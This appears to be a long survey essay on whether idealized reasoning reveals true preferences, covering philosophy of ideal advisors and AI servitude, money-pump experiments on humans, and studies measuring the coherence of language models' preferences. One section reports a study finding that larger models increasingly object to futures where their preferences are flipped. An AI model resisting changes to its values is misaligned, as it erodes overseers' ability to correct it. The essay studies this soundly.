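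The philosopher David Sobel raised related objections in 1994. An advisor who knows what every possible life is like may see your actual life as you would see your life after severe brain damage, and might even think you would be better off dead. Some lives are also hard to combine with full information. Part of what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community is not knowing much about the alternatives, so an advisor who remembers them can't experience that life as its members do.

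The order in which the advisor learns things may matter too. Suppose it samples a quiet life on a farm and then a life of concert tours. After the farm, the tours are thrilling, and it recommends music. If it samples the tours first, it arrives at the farm exhausted, finds the quiet a relief and recommends farming, even though it has learned the same facts. The advisor could forget each life before sampling the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it would still need standards for weighing them, and it isn't clear whose standards it should use.

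Railton's advisor needn't impose its own tastes, because it chooses for the actual person, just as a wine expert can buy a friend the sweet wine the friend enjoys. This reply helps with differences in taste, but it helps less if the expert has come to think that enjoying sweet wine is worthless.

Rosati also objects that full-information accounts identify people with their current motivations, although people may have ideals that conflict with those motivations. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's ideals are part of their motivation. A professor who wishes she cared less about money could then have an advisor who takes that wish into account. Rosati later proposed that the conditions for an ideal advisor should be ones the actual person, thinking normally, would accept as relevant.

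We could keep only the advice that is the same in every order of learning. This is cautious, but the advisor then couldn't recommend either farming or music over the other. That may be correct if the person never had a settled preference between them.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a similar ideal as the goal of an AI acting for humanity. The AI would work out what we would wish for if we knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were closer to being "the people we wished we were". It would act on the wishes that agree with one another.

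LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* distinguishes a person's decision from his volition. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A, but you know that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B goes against his decision but follows his volition, because he already wants the diamond and is only mistaken about where it is.

The rest of Yudkowsky's formula includes much bigger changes. If we became more the people we wished we were, some of our values would change, though in a direction we already favour. Growing up further together would expose us to new influences, which could give us values that nothing in us now suggests.

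*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a modern computer scientist. The scientist wants to know whether a large random pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, would eventually go blank. A hunter-gatherer who learned enough mathematics might come to care about this too. It is hard to believe he wanted to know it all along, the way Fred wanted the diamond.

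Yudkowsky anticipates part of this problem. He uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Fred's distance is tiny, because he would say "of course" as soon as he heard where the diamond was, while the hunter-gatherer's is enormous. Requiring wishes to agree also gives some protection against results that depend on the order in which people happen to learn things. But it would do little about an adaptive preference that nearly everyone shares, unless the extra knowledge and thought removed it.

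### Servants who want to serve

These theories start with someone who has values of their own, however bad their circumstances. But a developer who could choose an AI's desires could make it want the bad terms from the start. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defended making robots that want to serve human ends, and the debate has since been partly about what such a robot would conclude if it thought harder.

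In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen imagines a machine that makes artificial people to order, including one who loves doing laundry as much as we love food. They would have the same moral standing as humans, but he doubts that this makes it wrong to create them. We didn't choose our appetite for food either. He warns against assuming that the launderer is secretly discontented just because we would be. If the laundry ran out, we would owe the launderer more. The launderer can reflect on its desires and could reason its way out of this one, though that might be about as unlikely as our giving up food and sex. If it did, forcing it to continue would be wrong.

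Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, disagree. One of their cases is Douglas Adams's talking cow, which wants diners to eat it and is offended when someone orders a salad. They argue that the cow's life is worth more than a meal, and that the cow should be able to see that its life matters no less than the diners' pleasure. They blame its makers for its "failure of moral insight". They therefore propose that any AI with human-like moral status should have an appropriate appreciation of its own value.

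In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) considers servants that are about as intelligent as humans, enjoy their work and are free to leave, but have no desires unrelated to serving. He argues that creating them would impair their autonomy. Such a servant wants to vacuum only because a human wants a clean room, and all its other desires also derive from what humans want. Bales compares such a servant with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife utterly devoted to serving her husband, but notes that even she would have many desires of her own.

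Schwitzgebel and Garza's butler robot takes its preferences from its owner, even when they are inconsistent. If the owner prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so must the butler. A smarter butler might notice that these preferences expose it to a money pump, but it could not make them consistent without departing from its owner's. If the owner died, the butler would have to reorganise its desires completely, and anything it came to want for itself would probably be new.

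### Would a smarter servant discover that it had been wronged?

One answer is that it does, because the agent's low opinion of itself was a mistake, and better reasoning tends to correct mistakes. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, gives an argument that could lead a servant to correct this one. Someone sees a train full of passengers in a mirror, thinks they all deserve respect, and then recognises one of them as himself. It would be strange for him to decide that this passenger alone deserves none. A servant that respected every person except itself could notice the same inconsistency. If it then refused degrading work, the refusal would reveal the respect for persons it already had.

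The other answer is that the servant would have no such value to discover. Schwitzgebel's main example is Klara, the devoted robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Readers want to tell her that she matters as much as Josie, the girl she looks after, but Schwitzgebel thinks this would "resonate with nothing in her". If she cares about Josie and not about persons in general, the train gives her no reason to change. Bales likewise expects his servants would never give up their desire to serve, because they have no contrary desire to start the process. He also says they might well not resent their position.

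But "discovering that it had been wronged" could mean learning a fact or starting to object to it. Schwitzgebel and Garza assume that there are objective moral facts, and if they are right, a smarter servant might learn that its makers had treated it unjustly. It could understand this well and still carry on with its work, because, as Häggström said of the Go-playing AI, understanding ethics isn't the same as caring about it.

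Petersen seems to be right that the servant Bales describes has no hidden discontent. That doesn't make it acceptable to create such a servant. On Bales's view, it is wrong to make an agent whose only desires are to satisfy someone else's, whether or not it ever objects. Both philosophers admit that they could be mistaken about the ethics. Bales worries that he is treating AIs too much like humans, and Petersen sometimes can't shake the feeling that something is fishy about his own position.

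A later refusal might also deserve respect even if it came from a new value. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare two space probes that gladly fly into the Sun for science. One wakes up wanting to do it, while the other has a childhood, considers other careers and gradually comes to want the same thing. By the time they launch, they may be identical except in their memories, so they may well want the same thing if fully informed. But Schwitzgebel and Garza think the second probe has more claim to call the choice its own, even though it acquired the value along the way. They therefore think AIs that can reflect much as humans do should have time to explore their values and perhaps change them.

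Bales assumes that his servants want to serve from the moment they exist, but real AI systems may be different. He notes that training through machine learning might instead change desires a system already had, which would be more like brainwashing. If some trace of those desires survived, a smarter version of the system might recover them, and its refusal would reveal something it had wanted before. If training had erased them completely, the smarter version would have nothing to recover, even though the system had once wanted something else.

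## What do people do when shown that they are inconsistent or exploited?

Philosophers can only guess what a contented servant would want if it thought harder, but we can try something similar with people. Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have shown people that their preferences conflict, sometimes exploited the conflict to take their money, and recorded what those people then changed.

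Many of these experiments use a pair of bets like this one:

- Bet A gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points, and otherwise loses 150.
- Bet B gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points, and otherwise loses 100.

On average, bet A earns 385 points and bet B earns 386, so they differ mainly in risk. Many people would rather play B but put a higher price on A. Economists call this preference reversal, because the prices rank the bets in the opposite order from the choice.

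The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first reported preference reversal in 1971. When their subjects played for real payoffs, they chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one 32% of the time, and did the opposite only 5% of the time, according to *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003). Carelessness alone would probably have produced a more even split. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough for the chance of not winning. This inflates the price of the riskier bet much more than the price of the safer one. If they are right, people's choices are a better guide to what they want than their prices are.

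Economists were sceptical of preference reversal. David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit it in 1979 but confirmed it instead. Their subjects, playing for real money, made the usual reversal in 26% of cases and the opposite one in 8%. Glenn Harrison later calculated that an inconsistent decision in such experiments cost the subject only about 0.6 cents on average, which gave subjects little incentive to think harder. Braga replies that the true cost depends on how much the subject values the bet. Nobody can observe that value, and the cost could be several times higher.

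### A money pump in conversation

One college student compared two bets, A and B, three times and chose B each time. He also priced each bet three times, putting A at 500, 650 and 550 points and B at 400 every time. Lichtenstein then interviewed him and, according to the transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, tried to talk him out of his answers.

At first he didn't see much to fix. He found the pattern "kind of strange" but said it was reasonable. He said he might take 25 or 50 points off the price of A, but he wouldn't go below 400, because he thought the bet was worth at least that much.

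So Lichtenstein took him through a money pump. He paid her 550 points for A, then swapped it for B, which he preferred. She offered him 401 points for B, one more than his price, and he sold it. He now had no bet and 149 fewer points. He saw what was happening before she had finished, and asked how many times they were going to go through it.

He then agreed that his answers were inconsistent and said he might change something, probably the 550. Lichtenstein pointed out that he would have to lower it to 399. He replied that this would be "just to make myself look rational", since he wouldn't really sell the bet for that. He considered choosing A instead but admitted he would be happier playing B. Lichtenstein gave up, saying she had pushed him as far as she could without insulting him.

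The student gave up his claim that the pattern was reasonable, but he kept his choice of B, his price of 400 for B and his view that A was worth more than 400. He had understood every step of the argument but couldn't find a way to make his answers consistent that matched how he felt about the bets. If Lichtenstein had offered him the trades every morning for real money, he would presumably have refused one of them, but he could have done that by looking ahead, without changing his mind about either bet.

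Even the repair Lichtenstein suggested would have left a mistake. Someone who plays B can win at most 400 points and sometimes loses 100, so B is worth less than 400 to anyone who only wants points. She accepted 400 as the participant's true value for B because, she told him, he had made that perfectly clear.

### Losing real money

The student lost only imaginary points, but Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made subjects lose real money. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) describe the experiment in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*. Whenever a subject's choices and prices conflicted, the experimenters put the subject through a cycle of losing trades. The subjects then repeated the same tasks and lost money again each time they showed a reversal. They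 quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit. They did the same with new pairs of bets, so they had learned more than the right answers to one set of questions.

A subject can escape the money pump by changing either their choice or their prices. In a later experiment by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, people mainly responded by lowering their price for the riskier bet, which the student had refused to do. They might have realised that they had been overrating a small chance of a large prize, in which case the lower price is closer to what the bet was always worth to them. Or they might have learned to quote low prices for long shots in front of an experimenter.

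The subjects also gave lower prices in hypothetical questions, including some about chances to see a grizzly bear, where nobody could take their money. This suggests that they weren't only protecting themselves. But Cherry and Shogren also found that people who had been through a money pump, or had only heard one explained, tended to put lower prices on long shots that they met outside such pairs. These people may have gained a better sense of what long shots are worth, or they may have adopted a crude rule of pricing them all low.

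### Trading without a money pump

Loomes and colleagues doubt that these experiments tell us much about ordinary markets, where hardly anyone except a con artist exploits people so openly, so they tested whether ordinary trading would also remove preference reversals. They had 175 students at the University of East Anglia trade bets in groups of five or seven. The riskier bet gave a 19% chance of £18, and the safer one an 81% chance of £4. In each round, the students stated the prices at which they would buy or sell a bet, and the middle price in the group became the market price. They then learned the market price and whether they had traded. Each auction ran for six rounds, and at the end of the session the students chose between the two bets.

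When students were selling, 49 made the usual reversal in the first round and 10 made the opposite one. By the sixth round, 42 made the usual reversal and 19 the opposite one, so the total rose from 59 to 61. When they were buying, the numbers hardly changed, from 39 and 10 to 41 and 12. Each student chose between the bets only once, so all of these changes came from the prices they set. The average asking price for the riskier bet fell from £5.39 to £4.14, still well above its average payout of £3.42.

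Trading did reduce another inconsistency. People usually ask more for a bet they own than they would pay for it. For the riskier bet, this gap shrank from £1.46 to £0.53. Loomes and colleagues suggest that some people ask too much because they think they are bargaining, and that they stop once they see how the auction works. But a student who isn't sure what a 19% chance of £18 is worth to him won't find out from the market price. He may have only a rough range in mind and pick a figure from it each time, in which case he had no exact value for the market to reveal.

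*Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* (Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, 2009) reports a different result. In its repeated markets, moderate experience removed the usual reversal, but further experience produced the opposite one. People lowered their bids after bad outcomes, and there was little sign that they were copying earlier market prices. The two experiments may disagree because the East Anglia students didn't play any bets until the end of the session, so they couldn't react to losses between rounds.

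As traders gained experience in Braga and colleagues' markets, they went from one mistake to another, and their preferences were consistent only in between. If the markets had stopped at that point, the researchers could naturally have concluded that experience had uncovered what the traders really wanted.

### Letting people decide which side is wrong

A money pump makes inconsistent people lose money, but it doesn't show whether they think they made a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. The subjects first decided whether to have certain rules determine their choices. For example, someone who accepted transitivity and chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C. Anyone who rejected the rule would choose between A and C themselves.

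The subjects then chose between gambles in 33 problems, which the researchers had picked because people tend to break the rules in them. Finally, each subject saw the rules they had accepted next to the choices that broke those rules. They could change their choices, drop a rule, do both or leave everything alone.

Two of the six rules, transitivity and independence, are axioms of expected utility theory with money pumps behind them. These are the other four:

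- Irrelevant alternatives: if you pick a gamble from a set of three, you also pick it when one of the other two is missing.
- Dominance: you pick a gamble if, for every amount of money, it gives you at least as good a chance of winning more than that amount.
- Branch independence: if two gambles have a part in common, replacing that part in both of them doesn't change your choice.
- Consistency: you make the same choice whenever you face the same pair.

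The table's last three columns give the percentage of violations that subjects handled in each way. In the few remaining cases, they changed both sides or made a change that still broke the rule.

| Rule | Subjects who accepted it | Of those, how many broke it | Changed choices | Dropped rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance | 90% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
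| Transitivity | 83% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 83% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 24% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | 85% | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |

Across all six rules, subjects changed their choices in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. Subjects who accepted a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for subjects who hadn't accepted it, and the difference isn't significant.

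To check whether subjects accepted the rules just to please the experimenters, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C rather than A". Only about 10% of subjects accepted these. When subjects resolved a conflict between their choices and a rule by changing only one of the two, they changed their choices 79% of the time for the original rules and 36% of the time for the opposites.

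Nielsen and Rehbeck count a violation of a choice rule as a mistake if the person wouldn't stand by it after understanding it. But correcting a mistake doesn't always show what the person wanted. In one of their examples, a subject picks a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7. When the $7 gamble is removed, she picks the $6 one, which breaks the rule that removing an unchosen option shouldn't change the choice. The $7 gamble may have made the $10 gamble look good, because it offered the same chance of less money. She can satisfy the rule by picking the $10 gamble both times or the $6 gamble both times. Either would count as correcting a mistake, although they express opposite preferences.

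Nielsen and Rehbeck also leave open whether people who revise their choices are uncovering a preference or simply like being logical. In a later online version of the experiment, one subject reported finding the choices that broke the rule the hardest to make, and switching them all to what the rule would pick. This sounds more like using the rule to settle an open question than like discovering a preference.

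### Do the revisions hold up?

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data in *Reconsidering mistakes* and confirmed that people prefer all six rules to their opposites. But some people will change their choices to fit any rule, so we also need to know whether people do so more often for a sensible rule than for its opposite. Bayle and colleagues found good evidence of this difference only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. For consistency, too few subjects had accepted the opposite rule to allow much comparison.

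They go too far in concluding that people who break independence are rejecting it rather than making a mistake. The result may only mean that there were too few cases to show a difference. Bayle and colleagues also suggest that people may not see how the more complicated rules apply to their choices, even after an explanation. If so, some people may be breaking a rule without realizing it, not rejecting it.

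They also ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans on the rule about irrelevant alternatives. 78% accepted the rule, but 51% accepted its opposite, which suggests that many weren't paying close attention. People who broke the rule after accepting it revised an average of 21% of their violations to follow it, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. In the original laboratory data, the figures were 71% and 17%. People online still revised more violations of the rule than of its opposite, but most people left most of their violations unchanged.

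### Standing by a violation

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original design made the rules look too attractive by placing them next to absurd ones. They removed the opposites, called the rules "choice assistants", and let people revisit all their relevant choices, not only the ones that broke a rule. They also used gambles that gave people a reason to break the rules. One of their problems looks like this, with the chance of each outcome at the top:

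| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so dominance requires the first. But if the last column comes up, someone who took the first gamble gets nothing and knows that she could have had €30. If she hates that regret, she may take the second gamble even though she understands dominance.

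Herweg and colleagues call breaking a rule a mistake if the person corrects the violation and ends up endorsing the rule, and intentional if the person keeps the violation and ends up not endorsing the rule. About 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional. The researchers could classify about half of their subjects. Of these, 24% never broke a rule, 24% did so only by mistake, and 52% broke at least one intentionally.

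This is very different from Nielsen and Rehbeck's result, partly because they looked only at people who had accepted a rule before breaking it, while Herweg and colleagues also counted people who had never wanted the rule.

The disagreement about transitivity matters most here, since it is the rule that circular preferences break. Bayle and colleagues think that people regard breaking it as a mistake, but Herweg and colleagues found that more people broke it on purpose. The choice of gambles may explain the disagreement. As Bayle and colleagues point out, one option was clearly the best in two of the three transitivity tests that Nielsen and Rehbeck used, so anyone whose choices formed a circle probably wasn't concentrating. Herweg and colleagues took their gambles from research on regret, which can give people a reason to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. So we can't tell from circular preferences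 alone whether a person would want to correct them.

People have argued about independence for longer. Suppose you can have £1 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. Removing the 89% chance of £1 million that both options share leaves a choice between an 11% chance of £1 million and a 10% chance of £5 million, and many of the same people now choose the chance of £5 million. The economist Maurice Allais, who devised this kind of problem, thought that both choices were reasonable. Savage at first had the same preferences, but he changed one of them after thinking about it and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

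Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, gave 147 people choices of this kind and tested whether hearing the case for Savage's principle would persuade them to accept it. Herweg and colleagues report that people in these experiments often stuck to their original choices. Both teams agree that many people aren't making a mistake by their own standards.

Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball, who studied risky investments, found more willingness to change. They first asked people about simple gambles and gambles with several stages, and then showed them both versions together. On average, people revised their choices to fit independence. This may be consistent with Humphrey and Kruse's findings, because people may be willing to correct a choice that depended on the description of the options, but not to give up their preference for a certain million. The revisions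 also suggest that we should be careful about inferring how much someone dislikes risk from their first answers. Nielsen and Rehbeck chose their gambles to catch violations, so we can't infer from their results whether people generally become more or less cautious when they reconsider.

### Better reasoning or more pressure?

In these experiments, researchers gave people information about their own answers, or took their money, and let them try again. This didn't make anyone more intelligent, but a more intelligent person might notice the same conflicts without help, so the experiments imitate part of what greater intelligence would do. They support the claim that people who keep losing money to a money pump learn to avoid it. They don't show that people do so by discovering what they wanted all along, because lowering a price is enough to stop the losses, whatever the reason for lowering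 it.

The closest thing to evidence about intelligence comes from Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment with 500 participants, which focused on the independence rule. The participants also took a ten-question test of cognitive reflection, the ability to check an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. When participants had accepted the rule but broken it, those with below-average scores changed their choices in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% and dropped the rule in 30%.

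If better thinking simply made people more consistent with independence, the better scorers should have sided with the rule more often, but they did so less often. This is weak evidence either way, because it compares different people rather than the same people before and after their reasoning improved, and because high scorers also understood the instructions better. Nielsen and Rehbeck call the analysis only suggestive.

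The same experiment gives a reason to worry about pressure from the experimenter. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of violations, and to fit its opposite in 31% too. Hardly anyone could have a good reason to want the opposite rule, so some participants were probably confused or going along with whatever was on the screen. Lichtenstein told her student that she was pushing him very hard. He might have lowered his price for A to 399 just to be polite, and it would have looked as if he had discovered what the bet was really worth to him.

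## Do language models' preferences become more coherent or different as the models improve?

A language model learns to predict text, and its developers then train it to act as an assistant. Lichtenstein interviewed one student once, but researchers can ask a model thousands of questions about its preferences, and put the same questions to larger and smaller models. If the answers differ, the larger model's preferences may be more coherent, meaning that they fit together better, or they may favour different outcomes. As with the candidate and her three job contracts, we can't tell what a model now prefers just from knowing that it has become more coherent.

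### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed a model two possible events at a time from a set of 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The model had to choose one by answering "A" or "B". They repeated each question, usually ten times, and also asked it with the options swapped. In this kind of research, a model "prefers" an outcome if it usually picks that outcome over the other.

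They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the choices. They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies between answers, with average μ and variance σ². The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is then Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If a kayak has an average utility of 1, a horse has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the kayak about 84% of the time. If the fitted utilities also predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting, the model's preferences are coherent in this sense.

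Mazeika and colleagues report results for 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, though their list names 28 open models. They ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The more capable models had more definite preferences, and a utility function predicted their choices better. The researchers also checked random sets of three outcomes for circular preferences. A model that answered at random would have a cycle in a quarter of these sets, but the largest models had one in less than 1%.

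The larger models also followed expected utility theory more closely, valuing a gamble at nearly the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

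The low rate of cycles is impressive, but some of the improvement may come from larger models understanding the task better. Models sometimes answer "A" whichever order the options are in. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a way of expressing indifference, and the utilities fit better when they count such answers as ties. But a small model that couldn't compare the outcomes might also keep answering "A". When a larger model gives a definite answer, it may have a preference that the smaller one lacked, or it may be able to make a comparison that the smaller one couldn't.

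### Did the content change too?

Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable. This seems to be a finding about what the models value, and it might seem to support the view that intelligence pushes all agents towards the same goals.

But models' preferences can also look more alike just because they are less noisy. Suppose two small models have the same underlying preferences, but half the variation in each model's fitted utilities is random. The correlation between their utilities will be only about 0.5. If two larger models have those same preferences without the noise, the correlation will be 1.

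Less noise probably isn't the whole explanation. The researchers also scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. Larger models were more opposed to coercive power, the kind that relies on physical force. Models had a moderate preference for other kinds of power, and this didn't change with capability. If larger models differed only in having less noise, both tendencies should have become stronger.

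Even where the content of models' preferences did change, greater intelligence may not be the cause, because larger models differ from smaller ones in other ways too. Developers usually train them on more text, and may also put more work into their later training as assistants, which often includes teaching them to avoid violence. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models' preferences converge because the models learn from overlapping data.

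Developers can also change a model's preferences without making it larger. In another experiment, Mazeika and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. On questions it hadn't seen in training, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. So if two models differ in both size and training, we can't attribute a difference in their preferences to size.

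One finding complicates the claim that larger models are more coherent. When the researchers offered models $1,000 now or more money later, larger models' choices came closer to hyperbolic discounting. Mazeika and colleagues emphasise that hyperbolic discounting gives considerable weight to the distant future, but it also produces reversals like Alice's at the doughnut shop. A model's preferences can therefore contain almost no cycles among the outcomes it compares today and still conflict over time.

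### Do larger models object more to having their values changed?

Mazeika and colleagues tested this by describing futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had flipped. The stronger the model's current preference, the larger the flip. They measured the correlation between the size of each flip and how much the model valued that future, and called this correlation a corrigibility score. A low score means the model dislikes a future more when a stronger preference is flipped in it. The score fell as models got larger, so by this measure larger models object more to having their preferences flipped.

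This could be an early sign of goal preservation, an agent's tendency to keep its present values, or it could be another effect of coherence. A model that answers mostly at random will have a correlation near zero, because it can't consistently dislike the futures that conflict with its preferences. A more consistent model can have a strongly negative correlation even if it cares no more about keeping its values. Mazeika and colleagues also say that their results don't show models actively resisting changes to their values. The models rated futures in a questionnaire, which is much easier than preventing them.

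### Value ladders

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that these models are as coherent as Mazeika and colleagues think. They point out that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, so they think a better test is whether the preferences extend sensibly to new cases. For example, someone who would rather have a kayak than a horse should also prefer a better kayak to the same horse.

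They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and turned each into a ladder of seven statements that differ in one property. A ladder about a recession, for example, might go from a devastating recession to one that hardly anyone notices. The original statement is step 4. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people reviewed them, and GPT-5.5 checked the order of the steps. This left 100 ladders.

The researchers then compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model should choose a better step over a given statement at least as often as it chooses a worse step. If it picks step 4 over the horse 50% of the time and step 5 only 48% of the time, it fails for that combination of ladder and statement. Each model was tested on 3,000 such combinations, and the table shows how many it passed with and without reasoning (writing out its thoughts before answering).

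| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Larger models didn't reliably do better. GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller version, Mini, both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and weaker model, passed 60.0%, slightly more than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model more coherent than its teacher.

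Reasoning helped in five of the six pairs, most of all for GPT-5.4 Nano, but it made GLM-4.5 worse. This comparison is more useful for our question than comparisons between sizes, because only the model's time to think changes. Ajayi and colleagues think that reasoning brings out preferences that were already there, since it helped least with topics on which the models were least coherent, such as religion and personal freedom. But one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom are weak evidence for that. A higher score also doesn't show whether the model followed its old ranking with fewer errors or adopted a new one.

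### Do the two studies measure the same thing?

The two studies' measures of coherence overlap but differ. If a model prefers step 5 to step 4, step 4 to the horse, and the horse to step 5, both studies would count that cycle as incoherent. A fall from 50% to 48% isn't a cycle, so Mazeika and colleagues would treat it as a little noise around a stable utility, but Ajayi and colleagues count it as a failure.

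The ladder test is also strict because a single dip fails the whole sequence. The models passed 59.5% of the time on average. If dips were independent and equally likely at each of the six moves up a ladder, a dip rate of about 8% per move would produce that result. The models also seemed to understand the order of the steps, since they picked the better one about 97% of the time when they compared two steps of the same ladder directly.

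Ajayi and colleagues reply that models usually pick the same side nearly every time, so the failures aren't just small fluctuations. They also found that the models' choices tended to rise with the steps, even when the full order broke down. The fairest reading of both studies seems to be that the models' preferences point in roughly the right direction but are less orderly in detail than a rate of cycles below 1% suggests.

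The ladder test can also be too lenient. A model passes if its choices don't change from step to step, so one that always answered "A" would get a perfect score, because it would choose every step exactly half the time once the researchers had swapped the options. A flat result can be sensible if the model would rather save a species than have even the best kayak, but it doesn't show whether the model can keep seven steps in order. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and also some of the flattest results. In all six pairs, reasoning reduced the share of results with a clear trend, so some of its apparent benefit may come from flatter results rather than better-ordered ones.

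The studies also cover different models. Mazeika and colleagues tested some with as few as half a billion parameters, and their most capable ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. The smallest model that Ajayi and colleagues tested had about 3 billion. Neither study rules out the possibility that coherence improves a lot between a very weak model and a competent one and then stops depending on size.

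The lowest score in the ladder study, 10.1%, came from a version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text. The finished version scored 79.5% without reasoning. This gap is larger than any between two sizes of GPT-5.4, which suggests that later training matters a great deal. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers read the unfinished model's probabilities directly instead of counting its answers, and exact probabilities can reveal dips too small to show up in 20 answers.

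### Does a model work harder for what it prefers?

Even a coherent ranking may not describe a model's values. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models by the same method as Mazeika and colleagues. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The outcomes the models chose between included saving the lives of people of various nationalities and religions. Mazeika and colleagues had calculated from such choices that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

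Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays, grant proposals and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work was the best. Each task had two versions, one with an outcome the model ranked highly and one with an outcome it ranked low. Other language models judged the two pieces of work without knowing which was which. They preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

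The models could have done better work. When the researchers told the models how important it was to perform well, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. The models also did worse when success would fund something harmful, and the judges preferred that work to work done with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time.

This weakens the inference from "this model's choices fit a utility function" to "this model has goals that it will act on", but it doesn't show that the models have no values. A conscientious translator may tell you which charity she prefers and still do her best whichever one gets her fee. The result about harmful causes doesn't restore the inference, because Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. The models may have learned to be reluctant about certain requests without weighing the outcomes.

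### The hot mess hypothesis

Some researchers expect smarter agents to be less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. He observed that humans seem to be the smartest creatures on Earth but pursue inconsistent goals and sabotage themselves. If machines follow the same pattern, a superintelligence that single-mindedly pursues the wrong goal is less likely than many people fear.

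Sohl-Dickstein tested whether smarter agents are less coherent by asking colleagues to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five of them ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by how well a single goal explained each one's behaviour. Within each category, the smarter entries were ranked as less coherent. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and he calls the results suggestive rather than definitive. He also points out that a crow may be just as coherent as a sea anemone and seem less so only because we understand fewer of its actions.

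Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a version of the hypothesis on language models. They asked a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, as when the model keeps choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error.

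The longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was the clearest result, and it held for science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

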